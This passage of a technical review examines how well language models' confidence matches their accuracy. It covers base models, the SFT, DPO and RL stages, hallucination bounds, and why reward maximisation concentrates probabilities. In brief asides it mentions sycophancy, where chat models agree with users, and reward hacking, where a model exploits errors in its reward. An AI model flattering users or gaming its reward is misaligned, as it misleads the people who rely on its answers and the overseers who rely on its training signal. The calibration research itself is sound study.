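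P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, required extra training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and measured the share that were correct. They then added an output to the model and trained it to predict that share from the question alone. The table shows how well this worked for two versions of the 52-billion-parameter model, one trained only on trivia and the other also on arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Neither was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

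| Test | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Self-knowledge learned on one task transferred only partly to others. The version trained on trivia was very good at separating the arithmetic questions it could answer from those it could not, but its Brier score was poor because its probabilities were badly calibrated. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to almost every item, and its AUROC was not far above chance.

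P(IK) changed with the information in the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether P(IK) measured only how hard a question was in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different text. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46% and B's was 41%. On questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model therefore had some information about its own knowledge, but the differences were small, and general difficulty may explain much of the remaining variation in P(IK).

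Almost all these tests used base models. The exception was an RLHF model that was poorly calibrated, though Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this by rescaling its probabilities.

### Calibration over meanings

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in different ways, but most real questions do not come with a list of answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested open questions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 answers say Paris, 10 say Rome and 5 say Berlin, the model's answer is Paris with 70% confidence. The model is "semantically calibrated" if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

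Nakkiran and colleagues extend the earlier argument about replacing 90% with 70% to explain why predicting tokens might produce calibration over meanings. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its most likely meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Making every sentence with that meaning somewhat less probable would lower the log loss. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss, and then assume that training has already made the adjustments that are easy to learn.

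Whether an adjustment is easy depends on whether the model can predict its own answer. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start making "Paris" answers less probable at the first token. This requires an internal estimate, from the question alone, of how likely it is to end up saying Paris. The model can make that estimate without determining whether Paris is correct. This seems feasible for a simple factual question, but a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing the work.

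Nakkiran and colleagues fully prove only that calibration is equivalent to the absence of helpful adjustments. They support the other steps with weaker theorems and experiments. The explanation also applies only to questions that resemble the training text, so they would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA.

More than 650 experiments covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The questions included trivia, difficult facts, school mathematics and competition mathematics, and every prompt contained five examples. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, whether in a phrase or a full sentence.

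Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found no clear improvement with model size. One possible reason is that small models partly lack the skill of matching lettered options to answers, which isn't needed when measuring agreement between sampled answers.

Base models lost their calibration on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. On competition problems, the base version of Qwen3 14B had a calibration error of at most 0.03 when it answered immediately and about 0.20 when it reasoned first. The base models that reasoned were underconfident on the mathematics problems. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 go wrong in different ways. Confidence, measured by agreement between attempts, is 60%, but the most common answer on problems like this is almost always right. Someone relying on that agreement would trust the model too little, which is usually less dangerous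 than trusting it too much.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation more directly, using school mathematics problems and five Qwen2.5 base models. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict, from the question alone, which final answers the model would give. Calibration was good where the add-on predicted these answers well. Both prediction and calibration were poor when the models reasoned before answering, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. These results support the explanation, though they come from only one family of models and one dataset.

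Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. With step-by-step reasoning, however, these models tended to be underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems.

A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B helps separate the effects of the training stages. The version trained with SFT and then DPO was significantly miscalibrated, while the base model and the SFT-only version were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because SFT uses log loss and DPO does not. Nakkiran and colleagues write in their abstract that reinforcement-learning tuning "systematically breaks" calibration, but in the main text they say it "can break" it. The weaker wording suits the evidence better, since the theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training but does not rule it out.

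### What base models do not tell their users

Researchers got the good results for base models by giving them suitable prompts and either reading token probabilities or sampling dozens of answers. Someone who just types a question into a base model may get more questions back, as happened when GPT-3 was asked about the moon landing.

Base models are also bad at putting their confidence into words. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. These are the ranges of expected calibration error across the six models:

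| How the researchers measured confidence | Lowest ECE | Highest ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| P(True) for each option | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Percentage the model writes | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Phrase the model chooses, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.27 | 0.41 |

For the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the error was 0.04 with P(True) but 0.52 with written percentages. Both methods used the same answers to the same questions, so the difference came from how the model had to express its confidence.

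Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness across three families of models. They asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and gave the base models two worked examples to show the format. Smaller base models often stated 8 or 10 whatever the question, so their scores did little to distinguish one answer from another. Larger ones used more of the scale. Across the base models, the correlation between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer averaged only 0.12.

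Log loss trains a model to predict the confidence score that a human writer would put after an answer. People may often choose 8 or 10, and their scores describe their own reliability rather than the model's. Text prediction does not directly train the model to turn its token probabilities into an accurate written percentage.

For a similar reason, base models seldom output "I don't know". Kalai and Vempala point out that a model is unlikely to end a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text contains few such retractions. People who do not know something usually do not write about it. Further training can change this. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), instruction tuning made the smaller Gemma models decline more questions, including more that they could have answered.

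### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

A calibrated base model will also write false statements, and Kalai and Vempala prove a minimum rate for some kinds of facts. Their example is the statement that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. There is no general rule for telling whether such a statement is true, so a model cannot infer the answer if it has not seen the fact in training.

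Suppose a training set has a million documents, each reporting one true fact of this kind, and half a million of the facts appear exactly once. A document picked at random then has a 50% chance of reporting a fact that appears in no other document. The next document from the same source therefore has roughly a 50% chance of reporting a fact that is not in the training data. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the share of items seen exactly once.

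A model that imitates this source accurately has to produce unseen statements about half the time. But it cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and there are vastly more false ones, because for every lunch that somebody ate there are countless others that they did not. So almost all its unseen statements will be false. In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds for at least 99% of training sets:

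$$\text{false rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\times\text{true facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents. With a million documents, half the facts seen once and a million possible falsehoods for every true fact, the last two terms are 0.0003 and 0.007. A perfectly calibrated model would then state falsehoods at least 49% of the time when it generates statements of this kind. Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model whose rate of falsehoods is no higher than the share of facts seen once, so the bound cannot be made much stronger in general.

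The theorem makes the idealised assumptions that the training data contains no errors, there is no prompt, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. Without the assumption that unseen statements have equal expected probabilities, the error term grows with the number of training documents, and the bound eventually guarantees nothing. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship empirically and found that its strength varied considerably with the model and data, so the paper's conclusions are qualitative.

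The bound also doesn't explain many familiar errors. It doesn't cover arithmetic mistakes, because arithmetic follows rules, or invented book titles, because most real titles appear many times in a large body of text. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause those errors instead.

A model can make things up even when its token probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty. If asked what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch, a calibrated model might spread its probability over hundreds of plausible lunches. Any lunch it names will probably be wrong and will read like a fact, but its low probability, or the disagreement among 50 sampled answers, would show that it was a guess.

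In the theorem, "miscalibration" is how far the statements a model generates depart from the statistics of the training text, so a model that becomes miscalibrated in order to stop making things up need not become overconfident. For example, a model that only repeats facts from its training data never states a falsehood and need not be overconfident about anything. Its miscalibration in the example above is still about 0.5, because half of what the source reports is new and the model reports nothing new.

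Kalai and Vempala illustrate the trade-off with OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 before and after post-training, and note that the plots measure calibration on a multiple-choice exam. On such an exam the right answer is already among the options, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a model that invents fewer facts to assign less well-calibrated probabilities to those options.

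## Are chat models worse calibrated than their base models, and which training stage is responsible?

The best-known comparison of a base model with its post-trained version is in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4.

### The GPT-4 plots

OpenAI tested both versions of GPT-4 on the same part of MMLU and plotted the calibration of each. The horizontal axis shows the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, grouped into bins, and the vertical axis shows the share of options in each bin that were correct. Each question contributes four probabilities, so the plots cover low confidence as well as high. A perfectly calibrated model's bins lie on the diagonal.

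OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". A loss of ability probably doesn't explain this, since the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams.

The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training was responsible. OpenAI says it used RLHF but withholds the details of the training method. The report mentions additional SFT data and, for safety-related prompts, a second source of reward in which GPT-4 itself classified answers according to a written rubric. There is no plot for a model trained with SFT alone, so SFT, human preferences and the automated reward could all have contributed.

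### Six pairs of open models

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made a similar comparison with models that anyone can download. They used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 and 27 billion). They tested each chat model on MMLU with and without its chat template (the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's). Without the template, the chat model received the same plain prompt as its base model, so any remaining difference came from the training, not the prompt format.

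These are averages over the six pairs, with confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer letters:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Chat model without template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Chat model with template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

The ECE rose by 15.8 percentage points in all, 13.1 of which appeared without the template. The Brier score also got worse, even though higher accuracy would normally improve it. All six chat models were worse calibrated than their base models, but the size of the change varied greatly. The ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. In each family, the smaller chat model was worse calibrated than the larger one.

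An ECE of 0.421 is close to the worst that such a model could get by being overconfident. Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time, so if it gave almost 100% to every answer it chose, the gap would be 0.42. (The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but that calculation would give only about 0.21 in this case, so the published figures seem to cover the chosen option alone. This does not affect the comparison between base and chat models.)

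Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models explicitly how confident they were. They presented each of the four options as the answer and measured the model's confidence by P(True), by the percentage it wrote, or by the phrase it chose. The table gives the average ECE. Its last two columns differ in whether the answer appeared in the assistant's turn or the user's.

| Measure | Base model | Chat model, no template | Chat model, answer in assistant's turn | Chat model, answer in user's turn |
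|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 | 0.190 |
| Written percentage | 0.393 | 0.549 | 0.608 | 0.429 |
| Chosen phrase | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 | 0.240 |

The chat models were worse than the base models on all three measures when the answer was in the assistant's turn, as it is in normal use. The figures for stated confidence are so high partly because the models had to rate every option, and only one in four is correct. A model that states 95% for every option has an ECE of 0.70. In ordinary use, a model rates only the answer it chose, which is right much more often. The confidences were still inconsistent, however. Only one option can be correct, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but with the answer in the assistant's turn, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure.

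### Higher confidence in "its own" answers

Moving an answer from the user's turn to the assistant's raised average confidence in it by 16 points when measured with P(True), 18 with written percentages and 27 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this "ownership bias". It is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, so we would expect them to be more confident in the user's answers.

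Here, the model's "own" answer means any answer placed in the assistant's turn. The researchers inserted all four options there, including ones the model would never have chosen, so the higher confidence cannot come from reasoning that led the model to the answer. It depends on where the answer appears in the conversation, and perhaps on wording, because the prompts for stated confidence also changed from "the answer" to "your answer".

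The effect appeared on school mathematics, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. It also appeared in OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.2, where confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points on the three measures. The effect is therefore unlikely to be limited to small open models or multiple-choice questions.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident the model is. On the phrase measure, this brought the chat models' average ECE below that of the base models, but on P(True) their ECE was still about twice as high. The remedy changes no weights, so some of the overconfidence that users see depends on how the question is asked. It may not help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones, however. When three options in four are wrong and confidence is far too high, lowering it for every option reduces the ECE, even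 if right and wrong answers remain as hard to separate as before. The study does not report AUROC, which would show whether they became easier to separate.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Unlike these six models, Tülu 3 has public checkpoints from each stage of its training. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested its 8-billion-parameter version after each stage, starting from the base model Llama 3.1 8B. They used 22,267 factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. The model always wrote its most probable next token, and a program compared the result with a list of accepted names for the correct answer.

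They measure confidence as the $T$-th root of the answer's probability, which corrects for length, and call an answer confident if this figure is at least 0.95. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Number of confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% of questions | 0.28% | 63 | 4.2% |
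| SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 621 | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 852 | 13.5% |

The error rate among the model's confident answers roughly tripled, from about 4% to 13%. This is a serious loss of reliability, but much smaller than the almost fourteenfold increase in the number of confident errors, which Huang and colleagues emphasise. The two figures differ because the number of confident right answers also nearly quadrupled.

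A three-token answer with a probability of 0.95 on each token has a probability of only 0.86 as a whole, so a 13% error rate among answers that meet the 0.95 threshold doesn't by itself prove overconfidence. Comparing the training stages is more informative, because the answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage.

The net additions at each stage were also less reliable than those at the stage before. SFT added about 1,700 confident answers, of which 11% were wrong. DPO added about 2,150, of which 17% were wrong, and RLVR added about 970, of which 24% were wrong. If each stage raised confidence in all answers, increasingly doubtful ones would cross the same threshold, which would explain this pattern. The model could still have kept its ability to rank its answers.

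Huang and colleagues also measured the spread of the model's predictions for the first token of the answer, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and $e^H$ is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy. In Tülu 3, this number fell from about 38 in the base model to 17 after SFT, 9 after DPO and 7 after RLVR, with the largest drop at SFT.

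### How far to trust these numbers

The researchers ran a similar test on Zephyr, a chat model built from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. The base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT model 13, and the DPO model 655. The SFT count is misleadingly low because the SFT model answered in sentences of about 11 tokens, while the base model used about three. Many words in a sentence could easily have been different, so its average token probability seldom reaches the 0.95 threshold, even when the model is certain of the fact. Confident right answers also fell after SFT, from 13% of questions to 0.4%. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

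They treat first-token entropy as a way around this problem because it doesn't depend on the length of the reply. That works for Tülu 3, whose replies usually start with the answer. After DPO, Zephyr's replies ran to 30 or 40 tokens, and replies that long may well open with a word such as "The". Low entropy on that word is little evidence that the model is certain of the fact that follows. The Tülu 3 results are therefore better evidence about which training stage is responsible.

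The paper's results are inconsistent. In its main comparison of five pairs of base and chat models, accuracy falls after post-training, for example from 55.3% to 45.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. But in its breakdown by dataset, accuracy for the same pair rises on both PopQA and TriviaQA. It also reports 38 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model in one place, 23 in another and 63 in the stage comparison. The headline claim that post-training multiplies confident errors by 10 to 35 depends on the main comparison, so it is best not to rely on it until the discrepancy is resolved. The rise across the Tülu 3 stages comes from a single set of results and is large compared with these differences, but it still needs replication.

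Automatic grading is a smaller concern. Two annotators checked 500 of the chat models' confident errors by hand and confirmed that 493 were real factual mistakes.

A further experiment in the paper bears on the role of the chat format. Huang and colleagues gave three chat models the questions with and without their chat templates and counted confident errors:

| Model | Base | Chat model with template | Chat model without template |
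|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, removing the template eliminated 49% of the extra errors for Mistral, 85% for Llama and 66% for Qwen. The template therefore seems to account for most of the increase in Llama and Qwen, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of it to the changed weights. The remaining gap may also be partly due to the prompts, because the base models saw an instruction and two solved examples, while the chat models without a template saw only the question. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that solved examples can improve calibration.

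In the MMLU experiments, by contrast, the template contributed only about a sixth of the rise in ECE. This may be because MMLU only requires a model to pick a letter, with or without the template, whereas on an open question the template can change the kind of text the model is likely to write. Comparing base models tested with a plain prompt to chat models tested with a template therefore means attributing some of the format's effect to training.

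### Where the confidence arises in the network

A language model processes text through a stack of layers (32 in Mistral 7B), and only the last one produces the prediction. Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the final prediction step to an earlier layer's output to estimate which token the model would have predicted had it stopped there. They compared confident right answers with confident wrong ones.

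In both groups, the eventual first token took a stable lead only in about the last 15% of the layers. Until then, the two leading tokens had nearly equal logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The gap between them then grew past 4 within about three layers. A gap of 4 means that the leading token is about 55 times as probable as the runner-up. The pattern was nearly the same for confident errors and confident recall, so the timing of the decision was of little use for detecting wrong answers.

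When Mistral's chat model made a confident error, the correct first token was often several places below its top choice, especially for obscure facts. The median rank of the correct token was 6 on TriviaQA and 42 on PopQA, which has more questions about little-known people and works. In many of the PopQA cases, the model probably did not know the answer.

After DPO, the model's activations still carried about as much information as the base model's on whether a confident answer was right. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of several layers to separate right answers from wrong ones when the model had assigned high probability to both. Near the last layer, the AUROC was 0.809 for the base model and 0.804 for a model after ten passes of DPO.

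Little of this information could be recovered from the outputs. Among the confident answers of Mistral's chat model, the remaining differences in probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.66. Agreement among ten sampled answers reached only 0.54, close to chance, because the model usually repeated the same mistake. Both figures would be somewhat low for any model, because they exclude the easy cases where low confidence reveals an error. The researchers also tried five ways of catching confident errors without retraining, such as asking the model to check its answer. None removed more than about 8% of the errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers.

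### Limiting the margin in DPO

Huang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the DPO loss, which for one preference pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a constant. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $-0.5\beta$ at the start of training, about $-0.018\beta$ when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 4, and about $-0.0003\beta$ when it reaches 8. The slope never reaches zero, so increasing $\Delta$ always lowers the loss, whether or not the model has knowledge that justifies the increase.

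A model can widen the margin without becoming more confident, by making the rejected answer less probable without changing the probability of the preferred one. Huang and colleagues argue that when a model lacks the relevant knowledge, it widens the margin by scaling up its final logits, but this part of their argument is an assumption about how networks learn.

Their remedy is to replace $\beta\Delta$ in the loss with the smaller of $\beta\Delta$ and a cap:

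$$M = 3.8\,e^{-H/\log |V|}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the original model's prediction and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The cap is 3.8 when the original model put all its probability on one token, and falls to 1.4 when it spread probability evenly over the vocabulary. Once the margin reaches the cap, the slope is zero, so the pair no longer affects training.

The researchers tested this on Mistral's chat model, which already made 1,615 confident errors on the 22,267 questions. These are the results after different numbers of passes through the preference data:

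| Passes | Confident errors, standard DPO | Confident errors, capped DPO | ECE, standard DPO | ECE, capped DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 0.282 | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 0.324 | 0.291 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 0.391 | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 0.410 | 0.363 |

After eight passes, the cap had reduced confident errors by 35%, and accuracy was 47.6% with the cap and 43.8% without it. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%, because few margins had reached the cap. Standard DPO had also done little harm by then, adding 15 errors to the original 1,615. The cap therefore mainly prevents damage from prolonged training. Calibration still deteriorated with the cap, as the ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.363 while the number of confident errors fell.

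### When more SFT repairs calibration

In Tülu 3, SFT doubled the error rate among confident answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found a case where SFT had the opposite effect. They took a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained three copies further on the same material, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO is a variant of PPO that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The GRPO copy received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so its training was RLVR.

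The material came from the training questions of the same seven benchmarks the researchers used for testing, which cover reading comprehension, common sense, news classification, school mathematics and trivia. For mathematics and trivia, it also included the model's own answers, some right and some wrong, each paired with a question asking whether it was correct. Confidence was the probability of the chosen label on the classification tasks, and the probability of "Yes" to the correctness question on mathematics and trivia.

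| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After further SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After further GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After further DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The results are more mixed than the abstract's claim that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability". Both methods lowered the ECE compared with the starting model. GRPO left discrimination almost unchanged, and DPO reduced it slightly. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always certain becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. The results do support the narrower claim that, on the same data, GRPO and DPO left the model much worse calibrated than SFT did.

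Xie and colleagues sorted answers to yes-or-no reading questions by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. In the second-lowest group, the starting model was right 65% of the time, with an average confidence that rounds to 100%. After GRPO, accuracy was 72% and average confidence still rounded to 100%. After SFT, accuracy was 75% and average confidence was 76%.

The starting model's confidence still contained useful information. Nine of its ten groups of answers had an average confidence that rounded to 100%, but accuracy rose steadily from 65% in the lowest of these nine to over 99% in the highest. Confidence differences too small to show after rounding still ranked the answers roughly by how likely they were to be correct, so rescaling could correct much of the overconfidence.

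Calibration made a practical difference when Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for trivia questions whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the starting model's share of look-ups rose only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were near 0 or 1. The SFT model's share rose from 2% to 84%, so the researchers could control how often it looked things up. Looking up 58% of the questions gave the SFT model 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from looking up all of them.

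The contrast with Tülu 3 probably comes from the data. SFT fits a model's probabilities to the frequencies in its training examples. Here the examples included the model's own answers labelled as right or wrong, so the frequencies reflected how reliable it was on the tested tasks. Tülu 3's SFT used general examples of good answers, whose writers could not know which facts the model was unsure of. The DPO comparison is also somewhat artificial because the rejected answer for mathematics and trivia was an empty string. DPO therefore trained the model to prefer a correct answer over no answer, rather than over a plausible mistake.

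A calibration fix that depends on the training data may not carry over to other tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also lowered the ECE with SFT. But on tasks outside the training data, the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model's confidence became slightly worse at identifying its errors.

### Reinforcement learning can improve the ranking of answers

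Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found that whether reinforcement learning makes confidence less useful for choosing among answers depends on when confidence is measured. It should become less useful if reinforcement learning simply erased information about uncertainty. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model on the same mathematics problems. The SFT version imitated correct solutions by a stronger model. The reinforcement-learning version used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The third version used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token.

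The researchers measured the model's confidence by how concentrated its predictions were on its most likely tokens. They tested whether confidence before the model had written anything predicted success on the problem. They also had the model write 256 solutions to each problem and tested whether a vote among the most confident 10% gave better answers than a vote among all of them. The figures are averages over four sets of competition and advanced school problems.

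| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote among all solutions | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence in its finished solutions was a good guide to which ones were right, and using it raised accuracy by 5.4 points. The same procedure made the SFT and distilled versions less accurate. Before reasoning, however, the reinforcement-learning version tended to be more confident on problems that it would fail, with an AUROC far below 0.5. On the largest of the four sets, with 500 problems, the AUROC was 0.255. That confidence was still informative, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.745, but users would normally have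 no reason to suspect that it needed reversing.

The SFT version did best on a third test, in which the researchers abandoned solutions as soon as the model's confidence dropped too low. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, cutting the number of tokens to 30% raised the SFT version's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9%, and the reinforcement-learning version's from 21.6% to 22.9%. Li and colleagues explain this by plotting confidence over the course of a solution. After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong solutions at the beginning and diverged only once it had committed to an approach. The SFT version was more confident in right solutions for most of their length.

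These tests measure ranking, so a version could do well on them and still be badly overconfident. They also involve only one model, mathematics problems and rewards from a program. But they are enough to reject the general claim that reinforcement learning makes a model's confidence uninformative.

### How much of the blame belongs to RLHF

The Tülu 3 results show roughly how much each training stage contributed, though the answer depends on the measure. DPO added 363 of the 789 extra confident errors, or 46%, more than either of the other stages. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose slightly more during SFT (3.9 percentage points) than during DPO (3.5), and it rose 1.9 points during RLVR. By either measure, preference training (DPO) accounts for less than half of the change in this model. RLVR raised the share of wrong answers without using any preference data, so human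 preferences cannot be the only cause.

Results are more consistent for the preference stage than for SFT. Nakkiran and colleagues also found worse calibration after DPO than after SFT alone when they compared versions of Mistral 7B, and Leng and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was more inflated after PPO than before it. SFT increased confident errors in Tülu 3 but greatly improved calibration in the Qwen3 experiment. Its effect on calibration seems to depend mainly on the examples used.

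None of the stage-by-stage comparisons of token probabilities tests RLHF in its classic form, with PPO and a reward model trained on people's judgements. Zephyr's DPO stage used UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from an AI judge. The order of training also matters because each stage starts from the previous stage's model, so RLVR might have a different effect on a model that had never been through DPO. To measure RLHF's contribution properly, researchers would need to start several runs from one SFT model, use PPO with human preferences in one and other rewards in the rest, and report ECE and AUROC on the same prompts.

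## Why does maximising reward concentrate a model's probabilities?

A reward can be completely unbiased and still make a model overconfident, which may help explain why RLVR added to Tülu 3's confident errors.

### Always choosing the likeliest answer

Suppose a well-calibrated model assigns answer A an 80% chance of being right and answer B a 20% chance, so A is right on 80% of such questions. The model receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it always answers A, its average reward is 0.80. If it answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, matching these probabilities, its average reward is only $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$.

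More generally, if the model answers A with probability $s$, its average reward is

$$0.8s+0.2(1-s)=0.2+0.6s$$

This is a rising straight line, so the best value of $s$ is 1. Log loss is instead a curve with its minimum at $s = 0.8$. Even with a belief of 51%, reward is highest when the model always gives the likelier answer. That is a sensible way to choose answers, but the resulting 100% is misleading if read as the model's confidence.

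Korbak, Perez and Buckley call this "distribution collapse" in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible output. It is therefore a separate problem from reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the reward.

### The effect of the drift penalty

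RLHF also penalises drift from the starting model. Averaged over all possible answers to one prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model, usually the SFT model. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the best possible $\pi$ with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the slope to zero for each answer gives

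$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, this rearranges to

$$\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers. The new probability is proportional to the old one times $e^{r/\beta}$. The formula is the same for RLHF and RLVR.

In the example, A earns an average reward of 0.8 and B earns 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, training multiplies the odds of A by $e^{(0.8-0.2)/0.1}=e^6$, or about 403. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to about 1,614 to 1, and the probability of A rises from 80% to 99.94%. With $\beta=1$, the multiplier is only 1.82 and the probability of A rises to about 88%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the highest-reward answers that the starting model could give.

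*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1. These values depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling both the rewards and $\beta$ leaves the optimum unchanged.

At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty has little effect because it is much smaller than the reward gained by becoming overconfident. Raising the probability from 80% to 99.94% produces a KL divergence of about 0.22, so the penalty is 0.022, while the average reward rises from 0.68 to almost 0.80.

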